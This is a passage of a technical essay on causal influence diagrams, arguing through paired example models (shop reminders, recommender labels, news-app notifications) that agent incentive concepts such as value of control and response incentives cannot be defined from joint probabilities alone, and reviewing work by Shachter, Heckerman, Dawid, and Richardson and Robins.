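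The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Do and control were both worth 9 in the original tax example, even though income affects disposable income directly and the separation condition fails.

The diagram also has to include every common cause. An analyst who drew only an arrow from tax to disposable income would find that tax has no parents and wrongly conclude that learning the tax is zero is worth as much as setting it to zero. The joint distribution of tax and disposable income would not reveal the mistake.

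### Setting X and nothing else

All of this assumes an intervention that changes X and affects everything else only through X. Shachter and Heckerman call this a direct intervention. A direct intervention is atomic if it has exactly one option for each value of X, plus an idle option that leaves X alone.

Their illustration is W. W. Jacobs's 1902 story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. Suppose happiness is 1 point for wealth plus 5 for the son's safety. Setting wealth alone would raise the man's happiness by 1 point, but the wish also changed his son's safety, so his happiness fell by 4 points overall.

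Ordinary interventions have the same problem. A system upgrade meant to fix bugs may introduce new ones, and a bonus that raises sales also costs money. Whether an action counts as direct depends on how the world works. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* gives the example of a gas chamber with a freely moving lid. Placing weights on the lid sets the pressure, and the volume follows, while fixing the lid in place sets the volume, and the pressure follows.

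In *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, Matheson and Matheson (2005) call an intervention without such side effects pure. They also rate the quality of interventions from 0 to 1, because a slightly imperfect intervention on a variable can be worth very little even when a perfect one is worth a lot.

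## How can two diagrams with the same probabilities give different incentive verdicts?

The analyst who left income out of the tax diagram had the correct joint distribution of tax and disposable income, but still got the wrong value for setting the tax. More data would not have helped, because the probabilities were already exact. We can misjudge an agent's incentives in the same way even when we know the joint distribution under every policy the agent might adopt, because two models can agree on all of these distributions and still differ in value of control, response incentives or instrumental control incentives.

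Everitt and colleagues present two such pairs of diagrams in an appendix to show that these three concepts need a fully causal diagram. The functions they assign to the diagrams support only part of their conclusion, but small changes to the functions fix this. The appendix leaves out hidden common causes, which a third pair covers.

### One pair is enough

Write $\Pr_\pi$ for the joint distribution of the recorded variables under policy π. Call a definition of an incentive probabilistic if its result depends only on the list of these distributions, one for each policy. Then there is some function f such that, for every model $\mathcal M$,

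$$I(\mathcal M) = f\big(\pi \mapsto \Pr\nolimits_\pi^{\mathcal M}\big)$$

Any function of the probabilities alone must return the same result for two models with the same probabilities. So if an incentive concept gives different results for the two models, no such function reproduces it.

The argument does not depend on what f does. It could condition on an outcome, run a regression or measure how much one variable reveals about another. It could also work out the optimal policy first, since the list contains every policy's expected utility. One pair of diagrams therefore rules out every general definition based only on probabilities, including those nobody has proposed yet. Such a definition can still be right in some cases. Conditioning gave the right value of control for the disease example, and a definition may well work for a restricted class of models.

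Two models with the same list of distributions, one for each policy, agree on the value of information of every variable X that the decision does not affect. Each distribution is the policy's own factor multiplied by the conditional probability tables of the other variables. If we take a policy that gives every decision some probability and divide out its factor, the remainder is the same whatever the agent knows. We can then multiply in a new policy that also sees X and calculate how well it does.

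Carey and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Miller and others for the claim that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions. That claim is too strong if "incentives" includes value of information.

### Values that never come apart

In Model 1, a shop either sends a reminder (D = 1) or does not (D = 0), the customer comes back exactly when reminded (X = D), and U = 2X − D. In Model 1B, the customer behaves the same way but spends nothing, and an advertiser pays the shop 1 for each reminder. Then X = D and U = D, and the diagram has no arrow from X to U.

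If the shop sends the reminder with probability p, both models give D = X = U = 1 with probability p and D = X = U = 0 with probability 1 − p. No other combination ever occurs. The models differ only in the utility they assign to combinations that no policy produces:

| Reminder D | Return X | U in Model 1 | U in Model 1B | Probability in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − p |
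| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | p |

The value of control of X depends on the second row, where the customer returns without a reminder. In Model 1, that outcome made control worth 1. In Model 1B, the same outcome has a utility of 0, so the shop would keep sending reminders for a utility of 1, and control is worth 0.

In the third row, the reminder goes out but the customer acts as if it had not. This lowers utility from 1 to −1 in Model 1 but leaves it at 1 in Model 1B, so only Model 1 has an instrumental control incentive.

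These two models belong to a larger family. For any number a, let X = D and

$$U = aX + (1-a)D$$

Every member of the family has the same list of joint distributions, because U = D whenever X = D. Model 1 has a = 2 and Model 1B has a = 0. The value of control of X is a − 1 if a is above 1, −a if a is below 0, and 0 otherwise, so the same probabilities are compatible with any value of control from zero upwards. The instrumental control incentive is present for every a except 0, because changing X from 1 to 0 while holding D = 1 changes U from 1 to 1 − a.

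The first pair in the appendix is also of this kind: Everitt and colleagues set X = D and compare U = X + D with U = 2D. They conclude that X has both positive value of control and an instrumental control incentive under the first function, but neither under the second.

The diagrams' verdicts on the instrumental control incentive are right. Under U = X + D, the best decision is D = 1, which gives a utility of 2. Holding X at the value it would have had under D = 0 lowers the utility to 1. Under U = 2D, holding X at that value leaves the utility at 2.

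The conclusion about value of control depends on which values X can take. The figure limits D to 0 and 1 but gives no range for X. If X is also limited to 0 and 1, the agent already reaches the maximum utility of 2 by choosing D = 1, so the value of controlling X is 0 in both models. If X could also be 2, control would raise utility from 2 to 3 under the first function, and the conclusion would hold.

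The range of X does not matter at the level of graphs. Only the first graph admits positive value of control for X, because only it has an arrow from X to U. For the models to differ in value of control, at least one needs a utility function that is highest for a combination of X and D that no policy can produce. In Model 1 that combination is a return without a reminder, because the reminder itself subtracts from utility.

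### A reversed arrow

In Model 2, a user's interest in sport, Y, is a fair coin flip. A profile label, X, copies the interest, and a recommender sees the label and chooses an item, D. Utility is X, plus 1 if the item matches the label. Model 2B reverses the arrow between interest and label. The platform assigns the label at random when a user signs up, and the user's interest comes to match it, so X is a fair coin flip and Y = X. The recommender and the utility are unchanged.

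Let q₀ and q₁ be the probabilities of showing sport to users with label 0 and label 1. A policy is any choice of these two numbers.

| Interest Y | Label X | Item D | U | Probability in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 × (1 − q₀) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 × q₀ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 × (1 − q₁) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 × q₁ |

In Model 2, the factor of 0.5 is the probability of the interest, and the label follows with certainty. In Model 2B, the same factor is the probability of the label, and the interest follows with certainty. The best policy in both models is q₀ = 0 and q₁ = 1, which earns 1.5.

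In Model 2, making every user a sports fan raised average utility by 0.5 because the labels changed to match. In Model 2B, no causal path runs from interest to label, so the same intervention leaves the labels unchanged and average utility stays at 1.5. The value of control of Y is therefore 0.

For the same reason, only Model 2 has a response incentive on Y. Under do(Y = 1), a user with label 0 gets label 1 in Model 2 and sees sport, while in Model 2B both the label and the decision stay 0.

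The value of information must be the same in both models. Seeing the interest is worth nothing to a recommender that has the label and 0.5 to one that does not, because the interest reveals the label whichever of the two came first.

The second pair in the appendix has the same two arrangements of X and Y, but its utility is U = X + D. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Y can have a response incentive or positive value of control only in the diagram with Y → X. Value of control does differ between the models. When Y is a fair coin, always setting it to 1 raises average utility from 1.5 to 2 in the model with Y → X and has no effect on it in the other.

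Neither model has a response incentive, however. With U = X + D, the best decision is D = 1 for every X, so an optimal agent can ignore X and therefore Y. The word "can" in the paper's conclusion is therefore essential. If the decision observes X, the first graph admits a response incentive on Y, but the functions printed beside it do not produce one. Model 2 includes a bonus for matching the label so that every optimal policy responds.

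### Why solvers reverse arrows

An arrow in an influence diagram may point against the causal direction on purpose, because reversing arrows is a standard step in computing the best policy. *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* (Shachter, 2013; first published in 1986) describes influence diagrams whose arrows "do not represent causality" and show only one possible view of how the variables depend on one another. Many diagrams fit the same joint distribution, at least one for each ordering of the variables.

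Arc reversal turns one such diagram into another. Suppose an arrow runs from Y to X and neither has other parents. The diagram stores Pr(y) and Pr(x | y). To reverse the arrow, we compute

$$\Pr(x)=\sum_y \Pr(y)\Pr(x\mid y),\qquad \Pr(y\mid x)=\frac{\Pr(y)\Pr(x\mid y)}{\Pr(x)}$$

and store these instead. The second formula is Bayes' theorem. If Y or X has other parents, each inherits the other's, so that both tables condition on the same information.

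Reversing the arrow Y → X is allowed only if no other directed path runs from Y to X, since the reversed arrow would otherwise create a cycle. This condition also preserves the order of events around the decision. For example, if the agent sees Y before deciding and the decision affects X, the path Y → D → X rules out the reversal.

For example, suppose that 20% of users like sport (Y = 1) and that the label X is right for 90% of those who like sport and 90% of those who don't. With the arrow from Y to X, the tables are Pr(Y = 1) = 0.2, Pr(X = 1 | Y = 1) = 0.9 and Pr(X = 1 | Y = 0) = 0.1. With the arrow reversed, they are Pr(X = 1) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, Pr(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69 and Pr(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.03.

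Both sets of tables give the same probability to every combination of interest and label, and the tables for the item and the utility are unchanged. Every policy therefore produces the same joint distribution as before, so the same policies are optimal. Matching the label gives an average utility of 0.26 + 1 = 1.26.

The value of control of Y does change. With the arrow from interest to label, making everyone a sports fan gives 90% of users label 1 and raises average utility by 0.64 to 1.9, but with the arrow reversed, the gain is 0. Here the label is sometimes wrong and the two interests are not equally likely, so the disagreement in the second pair does not depend on perfect copying or equal odds.

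Reversal can also change the incentive on the variable at the other end of the arrow. In the earlier example, the report X agrees with a fair coin Y 75% of the time, and an agent sees only X and earns 1 if D = Y. Controlling X was worth 0.25 because the agent could make it copy Y. After reversal, X is a fair coin and Y agrees with it 75% of the time. X no longer depends on Y, so the agent can't make it more accurate. The best the agent can do is still 0.75, so the value of controlling X is 0.

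Solvers reverse arrows so that they can delete nodes. A node is barren if it is not part of the question and no path of arrows leads from it to anything that is. Deleting a barren node changes no relevant probability. In the sports example, Y has no children once its arrow to X has been reversed, so the solver removes it and then finds the best item for each label. Shachter proves that any node can be removed by reversing its outgoing arrows one at a time. When the node has only one child, the solver does not need to compute the node's new table. The method in *A symbolic algebra for the computation of expected utilities* (2016) still reverses some arrows first and then deletes the nodes that this makes barren.

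Suppose a university predicts applicants' grades, and race affects grades only through the high school. A solver can reverse the arrow from race to high school and delete race, and the optimal predictor it finds is still correct. But the new diagram can't be used to determine whether the prediction would change if the applicant's race were different, because it has no node for race. If somebody keeps the race node and reads the reversed arrow causally, they will conclude that the prediction would not change, because changing race would leave the high school as it was. The original diagram, however, admits a response incentive on race.

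Analysts knew that the two directions had different uses. *A Backwards View for Assessment* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2013) recommends building a model in the causal direction, because people find it easier to state probabilities that way, and then reversing it for use. In its medical example, heart failure and a kidney disease arise independently. Heart failure tends to enlarge the heart, which an x-ray can show. The kidney disease tends to make urine frothy, and both diseases cause swollen ankles. A doctor needs the probabilities of the diseases given these signs, so the reversed diagram has arrows from the x-ray, the ankles and the urine to the diseases.

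The reversed diagram is the right one for diagnosis, but it gives wrong answers about value of control. Read causally, it implies that retouching the x-ray could treat heart failure. It also omits the effect of heart failure on the heart's size, so preventing heart failure would seem to have no effect on whether the heart enlarges.

Arrows can also be reversed in coarser versions of influence diagrams. *Interval influence diagrams* use ranges where ordinary ones use single probabilities, and in *Interval Influence Diagrams* (2013) reversing an arrow again leaves each joint distribution unchanged. *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2013) keeps only the sign of each influence, and a reversed arrow has the same sign as the original. If finding heart failure makes an enlarged heart more likely, then finding an enlarged heart makes heart failure more likely, but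 causal influence can't be reversed in this way.

### A hidden common cause

In the first two pairs, every variable that mattered was on record. In the third, the record leaves one out.

A news app can send a weekly digest (D = 1), which earns one click for certain. Some users click once more, and U is the total number of clicks. Half the users have notifications on (X = 1). In Model 3, X is a fair coin, and having notifications on raises the probability of a further click from 0.1 to 0.9. In Model 3B, notifications have no effect on clicks. Half the users are keen on news (H = 1), and keenness alone produces the further click, so U = D + H. Keen users tend to switch notifications on, so X matches H 90% of the time. The app has no record of keenness.

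| Notifications X | Further click | Model 3: Pr(X) × Pr(click given X) | Model 3B: Pr(H) × Pr(X given H) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | no | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 |
| off | yes | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
| on | no | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
| on | yes | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 |

The digest is independent of all this in both models, so for a policy that sends it with probability p, we multiply each row by p or 1 − p and add D to the clicks. Both models then have the same joint distribution of X, D and U for every p. The best policy is always to send the digest, which earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

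In Model 3, switching everyone's notifications on raises expected utility from 1.5 to 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the value of control of X is 0.4. In Model 3B, switching them on leaves expected utility unchanged, so the value of control is 0. The other three concepts give the same result for X in both models. The digest is worth sending whether or not notifications are on, so seeing X has no value and the decision does not respond to it. The digest also has no effect on X, so there is no instrumental control incentive.

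A definition based on conditioning would assign X a gain of 0.4 in both models, because users with notifications on click 0.4 more than the average user. That is correct in Model 3, where X has no parents, so conditioning on it gives the same result as setting it. In Model 3B the same calculation attributes the effect of keenness to notifications.

The probabilities are not even enough to determine whether switching notifications on for everyone would help. Half of users already have them on, and 90% of those users click, which contributes 0.45 to the average number of further clicks. Switching notifications on should not change what these users do. There is no data on how the other half would behave with notifications on, and anywhere from none to all of them might click. The average would therefore be between 0.45 and 0.95, compared with 0.5 now. It would fall to 0.45 if the users who switched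 notifications off dislike them so much that none would click with them on.

### Ways around the argument

An incentive definition is still probabilistic if it uses the probabilities to choose a diagram, for example the simplest one that fits, and then computes the incentive from that diagram. When two diagrams have the same probabilities but different incentive verdicts, the definition chooses the same diagram in both cases, so its verdict is wrong in one of them.

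Choosing the simpler diagram does not always settle the verdict either. In the first pair's family, a = 0 gives the arrows D → X and D → U, and a = 1 gives D → X → U. Both diagrams have two arrows, but only the second has an instrumental control incentive on X. In the third pair, Model 3 is simpler because it has no hidden variable, but its simplicity is not evidence that the users of a real app lack one.

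A better reply is that the first pair is an unusual case, because real customers sometimes return without a reminder or ignore one. If 5% of customers, at random, did the opposite of what the reminder predicts, all four combinations of D and X would occur. A customer who returned without a reminder would then bring in 2 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 1B, so the two lists of joint distributions would differ.

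This works for the first pair, but only if the exceptions happen by chance. If the customers who return unprompted are the richer ones, we can learn little from their spending about what an ordinary customer would spend on returning. The third pair shows this problem clearly. The two models still match even though every combination of notifications, digest and clicks that they allow has positive probability. Imperfect copying did not help with the second pair either, as the example of the 90% accurate label showed.

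One could also argue that the difference between the two diagrams in a pair doesn't matter. Every policy has the same expected utility in both, so the same policies are optimal, and the two shops will behave identically as long as they can only send reminders. Someone who only wants to predict which of its present options an optimal agent will choose can ignore the difference.

Shachter and Heckerman define value of control as the most a decision-maker should be willing to pay a hypothetical wizard for optimal control of a variable, so it concerns an option the decision-maker does not currently have. The shop in Model 1 should offer the wizard up to 1 for control over whether customers return, and the shop in Model 1B should offer nothing, even though their records are identical until the wizard arrives. If we treat the two situations as the same, we can't determine what the shop should pay.

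Supplementing the probabilities with causal assumptions about only the agent's decision does not distinguish the models either. In each of the three pairs, both models already satisfy the weaker causal condition that Shachter and Heckerman use, which constrains only what the agent's decisions affect.

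## Is it enough for a diagram to be causal about the agent's own decision?

In 1994 and 1995, David Heckerman and Ross Shachter worked out a causal condition for the influence diagrams used in decision analysis. It concerns only what a person's decisions can change, and it allows all the other arrows to show mere dependence. That works for choosing the best available decision, but both diagrams in each pair satisfy the condition and still imply different incentives.

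### Unresponsive variables

The condition builds on Leonard Savage's decision theory, in which an act and the state of the world together determine every consequence. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be bad. Adding it to the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it is bad.

Let $X[S,d]$ be the value of X when the state of the world is S and the act is d. X is unresponsive to the decision D if, in every state the decision-maker thinks possible, X takes the same value whatever the act. X is unresponsive to D *in states limited by Y* if any two acts that give Y the same value also give X the same value:

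$$Y[S,d_1]=Y[S,d_2]\ \Rightarrow\ X[S,d_1]=X[S,d_2]$$

*Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* applies this to a physician who recommends for or against a drug. The patient then takes it or not, and recovers or not. Two acts and four possible outcomes give 4² = 16 conceivable states of the world, each describing how the patient would react to either recommendation. In one state, for example, the patient takes the drug only if the physician recommends it and recovers only with the drug. In four of the states, the patient makes the same choice about the drug under both recommendations but recovers under only one. If the physician considers those four impossible, recovery is unresponsive to the recommendation in states limited by whether the patient takes the drug.

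A variable that is unresponsive to a decision is always probabilistically independent of it, but an independent variable can still respond to the decision. If somebody bets on a fair coin, the chance of winning is 1/2 whether they choose heads or tails, yet in each state of the world one bet wins and the other loses. A diagram without an arrow from the bet to winning has the correct probabilities, but it wrongly shows the bet as having no effect on whether the person wins.

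Limited unresponsiveness does not imply conditional independence either. Suppose half the patients carry a gene that makes them take the drug whatever the physician recommends, and the drug never cures them. The others follow the recommendation, and the drug cures them if they take it. If the physician recommends the drug at random, half of those who take it on a recommendation recover, while nobody who takes it against advice does. Among patients who take the drug, the recommendation is therefore informative about recovery, although it affects recovery only through the drug.

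Apart from some technical exceptions, Shachter and Heckerman call an influence diagram causal if it meets two requirements. A variable with no directed path from any decision must be unresponsive to the decisions. And if some set of variables intercepts every directed path from the decisions to X, then X must be unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by that set.

### Causes relative to decisions

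They use the same idea to define a cause. A set of variables C is a cause of X with respect to the decisions D if X is unresponsive to D in states limited by C, and no smaller subset of C meets this condition. In the medical example, the recommendation is a cause of recovery, and so is taking the drug.

The patient's genotype is unresponsive to the recommendation, and Heckerman and Shachter prove that an unresponsive variable cannot be among the causes of anything. They admit that this may seem unappealing, since we would like to call a gene a cause of recovery. Their remedy is to add to the diagram a decision that would change the gene, such as gene therapy, even if nobody can carry it out. Therapy is then a cause of genotype, and genotype and drug-taking together can be a cause of recovery. If the therapy has a side effect on recovery, however, therapy has to replace genotype in that pair.

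Whether one variable causes another depends on which decisions we consider. Heckerman and Shachter give the example of someone who believes that changing a person's chromosomes at conception would alter their risk of breast cancer but that a sex-change operation at birth would not. Given those beliefs, gender causes breast cancer with respect to the first decision but not the second.

*A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* presents it as an advantage that a diagram need only be causal about the agent's own decision. Other approaches require a causal explanation for every dependence between two variables, but a decision-maker may be able to act rationally without explaining them all. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* goes further and argues that recognizing a cause has no benefit unless we can intervene.

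### Why both diagrams pass

In Model 1, the shop's reminder D brings the customer back (X = D), and utility is 2X − D. In Model 1B, the customer's return earns nothing and utility is D. Both diagrams trivially meet the first requirement because X and U are downstream of the decision. They also trivially meet the second, because an arrow runs directly from D to U and so X does not lie on every path between them.

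The definition of cause does not distinguish the two models. When the reminder D is the only decision, the customer's return X and the utility U each equal D in both models, so any two acts that leave X the same also leave U the same. The return is therefore a cause of utility with respect to the reminder, even in Model 1B, where the return is worth nothing. By the same reasoning, utility is a cause of the return.

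Model 1B would pass even with a diagram that is wrong about where the money comes from. Suppose an analyst draws D → X → U, so that the reminder earns money only by bringing the customer back. X now intercepts the only path from D to U, so the condition requires U to be unresponsive to D in states limited by X. U meets this requirement because X changes whenever the reminder does.

Pair 2 passes for a simpler reason. In Model 2 the profile label copies the user's interest, while in Model 2B the interest comes to match the label. The recommender sees the label and then chooses an item, so its choice cannot change either variable. Both diagrams have no directed path from the item to the label or the interest, as the condition requires. Since neither variable responds to the decision, neither has any causes with respect to it, and the arrow between them can point either way. (Heckerman and Shachter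 mostly leave out arrows into decisions. If we treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision, those arrows disappear and the result is the same.)

### Canonical form

Heckerman and Shachter also define a stricter kind of diagram, which can be used to work out what would have happened under another decision. An influence diagram is in canonical form if every variable that responds to the decisions is downstream of at least one decision, and every variable downstream of a decision is a deterministic function of its parents.

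To get there, the analyst moves the uncertainty into mapping variables, which represent the different ways one variable could depend on others. The mapping variable from recommendation to drug-taking has four values: the patient complies, defies, always takes the drug or never takes it. The user's temper in the clicks example was also a mapping variable, since it determined how a user would react to each post. Mapping variables are unresponsive to the decisions, so a patient who is a complier remains one whatever the physician recommends.

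This form requires more probabilities. Two are enough to describe how often patients take the drug under each recommendation, but three are needed for the four kinds of patient. The form also lets the analyst value information that an ordinary influence diagram cannot handle. Nobody can observe whether a smoker will get cancer before the smoker decides whether to quit, but a test might measure how susceptible the smoker's lungs are to smoke. Such a test could be worth at most the value of information about the mapping variable. Unlike the noise terms in a structural causal influence model, mapping variables may depend on one another.

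Canonical form does not distinguish the models within each pair either, because all four diagrams are already in canonical form. In Models 1 and 1B, X and U are deterministic functions of their parents. In Models 2 and 2B, the label and the interest are unresponsive, and utility is a function of the label and the item.

In the medical example, a mapping variable for how recovery depends on the drug would have four values: helped, hurt, always cured and never cured. But some patients take the drug under either recommendation, and we cannot learn from any available act how they would fare without it, so it is undefined whether the drug helps them or they would recover anyway. Heckerman and Shachter allow this mapping variable only when the diagram includes a decision that can set whether the patient takes the drug. In the shop, likewise, no available act separates the customer's return from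 the reminder, so the effect of the return alone on utility is undefined until someone adds a way to set it.

### Adding a decision that sets X

If the problem is that the diagram lacks a decision, we can add one. Let F be a new decision node with three values: "idle", which leaves X alone, "set to 0" and "set to 1". We can calculate the best choice for F by ordinary probability, as for any other decision, without special notation for interventions. Shachter and Heckerman define the value of do with such a node. For the value of control, they use a node that sets how X depends on its parents instead of setting X itself. So incentive concepts may seem to need only probabilities, as long as the diagram has enough nodes.

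The statistician Philip Dawid has built a general theory on such nodes, which he calls regime indicators. Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, considers a treatment T, a response Y and an indicator whose three values stand for giving the treatment, withholding it, and leaving the choice to an outside source, as in observational data. The indicator has no probability distribution, because it only labels which regime applies. A causal assumption then becomes a statement that some probabilities are the same across regimes. The simplest is that Y is independent of the indicator given T, which means that treated patients have the same distribution of responses whether or not somebody imposed the treatment. Dawid argues that this makes do-operators, potential responses and error variables unnecessary.

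We can test the objection by adding F to both members of Pair 1. Let p be the probability that the shop sends the reminder.

| F | U in Model 1 | U in Model 1B | Expected U in Model 1 | Expected U in Model 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| idle | D | D | p | p |
| set X to 0 | −D | D | −p | p |
| set X to 1 | 2 − D | D | 2 − p | p |

In Model 1, the shop does best by setting X to 1 and sending no reminder, which gives a utility of 2. In Model 1B, its highest possible utility is 1. No rule for X does better than a fixed value in either model, so the gains of 1 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 1B are also the values of control, and ordinary probability is enough to compute them.

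Only the idle row comes from the original list of joint distributions. It does not determine the other two rows, which differ between the models. In the larger family U = aX + (1 − a)D, the idle row is D for every a, while setting X to 1 gives a + (1 − a)D. The value of a captures the causal fact about whether the customer's return earns money. Adding the node lets the model represent this fact, but whoever adds it still has to decide which a applies.

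Heckerman and Shachter had already found the same problem in the coin bet. Suppose one variable records whether the bet matches the coin and another records whether the person wins. Each is then a cause of the other with respect to the bet. They note that a decision that controlled one variable without affecting the other would break this symmetry. In the enlarged Pair 1, the customer's return and the reminder together are a cause of utility in Model 1, while the reminder alone is a cause of utility in Model 1B.

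The second pair works the same way if we add a node that sets the user's interest. Setting the interest changes the labels in Model 2 but not in Model 2B. In Dawid's terms, the label is independent of the indicator given the interest in Model 2, and unconditionally independent of it in Model 2B. Both statements are consistent with the same distribution in the idle regime.

### What is left of the objection

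Dawid writes that the observational properties of the idle regime justify a causal interpretation only with further assumptions that connect the regimes, and that these assumptions need a justification that depends on the context. Judea Pearl had pointed out that adding an indicator to two observationally equivalent graphs can make them causally different. In his reply, *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2022), which has the same title as the 2021 article, Dawid writes that he always starts from a graph with its indicators in place, "already encoding my causal assumptions", rather than from a purely observational graph. He concludes that he and Pearl essentially agree about where to start and that Pearl simply leaves the indicators out of the drawing.

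The objection is still right that a causal claim can be written as a claim about probabilities, provided the list of probabilities covers more than the agent's policies. Let F have one value for each rule g that could produce X, as well as "idle". Then

$$\mathrm{VoC}(X)=\max_{\pi,\,g}\mathbb E_\pi[\,\mathcal U\mid F=g\,]-\max_{\pi}\mathbb E_\pi[\,\mathcal U\mid F=\text{idle}\,]$$

and every term is an ordinary expectation. The argument from the pairs rules out definitions based on one joint distribution per policy. It does not rule out definitions based on one per policy and regime.

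Dawid prefers this form because it makes the assumptions explicit. A modeller can also add indicators only where an intervention makes sense. In one of Dawid's examples, an arrow runs from Z to X but only X has an indicator. The diagram therefore doesn't specify what would happen if Z were set, and the arrow is compatible with Z and X merely sharing a common cause. Heckerman and Shachter similarly reason causally only about the available decisions. Their work also covers the fully causal case, since a diagram in canonical form with an intervention node for every variable, and no other decisions, amounts to Pearl's structural model.

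Dawid's form is a minority choice, and he says he has pursued it "pretty much single-handedly". It doesn't change how much one has to know about the shop to apply the incentive concepts, but it makes gaps in that knowledge easier to see.

### Regimes and potential responses

Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, compare Dawid's theory with their own, which uses potential responses. In their graphs, an intervention splits a variable into its natural value, which it would have taken without the intervention, and the value imposed from outside. The natural value keeps the incoming arrows, and the imposed value keeps the outgoing ones. They show that, with some changes to Dawid's theory, the two theories are the same up to the labels on the variables. The response Y under do(T = t) in their theory corresponds to Y in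 Dawid's regime "set T to t".

Both theories need a link between a variable's natural value and its imposed value. Richardson and Robins assume that imposing the value a variable would naturally take changes nothing else. In the shop, the natural value of X is D. If the shop sends a reminder and somebody imposes a return, utility must be 1, as recorded. If it sends no reminder and somebody imposes the absence of a return, utility must be 0. Both models satisfy this. They differ in the other two combinations, a return without a reminder and a reminder without a return, where the assumption does not determine utility. Translating between the theories therefore does not supply the missing facts.

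Richardson and Robins also object that the regime form cannot always be used to distinguish a genuine effect from a coincidence. In their example, a manufacturer of dietary supplements finds that regular users have lower cholesterol, although hidden differences between users and non-users affect the result. It then pays a testing company to confirm the finding in a randomized trial. To win more business, the testing company alters the software that measures cholesterol so that the trial matches the earlier study. Cholesterol is now independent of the regime given supplement use, just as it would be if the supplement worked as the first study suggested. They argue that the theory needs the natural value of treatment as an extra variable to rule out such cases.

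Dawid (2024), in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, accepts that the two theories are nearly equivalent but rejects this objection. He replies that the values of an indicator stand for carefully described interventions. If someone really had to choose whether to undergo the rigged intervention, the earlier study would be a good guide to what the rigged measurement would show. A clean intervention on supplement use is a different regime, and a diagram for it means something different even if it looks the same.

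This reply is sound, but it depends heavily on how the regime is described. Value of control concerns a change to X that affects other things only through X, and whether an intervention was of that kind cannot be determined from the probabilities in a regime. In Heckerman and Shachter's example, a physician gives a drug secretly. If the drug works chemically, this affects recovery only through whether the patient takes it, but if the drug works only as a placebo, the secrecy itself affects recovery. The physician therefore needs to know how the drug works before labelling the node.

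Dawid and his critics are also discussing only the effects of interventions. He thinks potential responses aren't needed to study those effects, but concedes that they seem unavoidable for questions about what would have happened in a particular case.

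## How much causal information does each incentive concept need?

Dawid's regimes describe the results of interventions as well as policies. This is enough to calculate value of control, but not always enough to identify the two newer concepts, response incentives and instrumental control incentives. Two models can predict the same outcome for every possible experiment on their recorded variables and still differ in whether a variable has one of these incentives.

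Value of information needs the least causal information, followed by value of control, instrumental control incentive, and response incentive, which needs the most. The argument again uses pairs of models. An experiment here means setting one or more recorded variables to fixed values, under any policy, and recording the rest.

Most of the pairs rely on the same trick. The exclusive or of two values, written a ⊕ b, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. If e is a fair coin flip, then a ⊕ e is also a fair coin flip, whatever a is. So a can affect the outcome in every case without changing how often each outcome occurs.

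### Value of information: probabilities and a proviso

The joint distributions are enough to determine the value of information of X, given the causal assumption that the decision does not affect X.

In Model 4, an agent chooses D, X equals the result of a fair coin flip e, and the agent's utility U is 1 if D = X. Model 4B is the same except that X = D ⊕ e. X is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is independent of D in each model, so any given policy produces the same joint distribution of D, X and U in both.

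In Model 4, an agent that sees X can match it and earn 1 instead of 0.5, so X has a value of information of 0.5. In Model 4B, the agent can't see X before it chooses, because X depends on its choice. Matching X would require D = D ⊕ e, which is impossible when e = 1. The agent wins exactly when e = 0, whatever it chooses, so nothing it could learn in advance would help. A calculation from the probabilities alone would still give X a value of information of 0.5.

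Experiments don't settle the matter either, because setting D to 0 or 1 leaves X a fair coin in both models. The proviso concerns whether X would have been the same in this particular case if the agent had decided differently, as in Heckerman and Shachter's coin bet. We can usually tell from the order of events, since this morning's newspaper delivery cannot depend on whether Mr Jones waters his lawn this afternoon. For a variable that comes after the decision, such as tomorrow's weather, somebody has to judge whether the decision affects it.

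### Value of control: the results of interventions

Value of control lets the agent choose a rule g for X along with its policy π. If the noise terms are independent, the probability of a complete course of events v is then

$$\Pr(v)=\pi(d\mid \mathbf{pa}^D)\;g(x\mid \mathbf{pa}^X)\prod_i \Pr\big(v_i\mid do(\mathbf{pa}_i)\big)$$

where the product runs over all the other variables. The agent chooses π and g, and an experiment that sets a variable's parents measures each remaining factor. The results of experiments therefore determine the expected utility of every combination of policy and rule, and the value of control is the gain from the best one.

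The definition also lets the new rule use X's noise term, which no experiment records. This causes no problem when the noise terms are independent, because X's noise then affects only X. The agent could use it only to randomize, and a randomized rule never does better than the best deterministic one.

Whether X shares its noise with utility can affect how much the agent gains by choosing a rule for X. Suppose X is always 0, and U = 1 if X equals h, a hidden fair coin with values 0 and 1. If h is also X's noise term, the agent can adopt the rule X = h and raise expected utility from 0.5 to 1. If X's noise term is an unrelated coin, no rule does better than 0.5. Every experiment on X and U has the same result in both cases.

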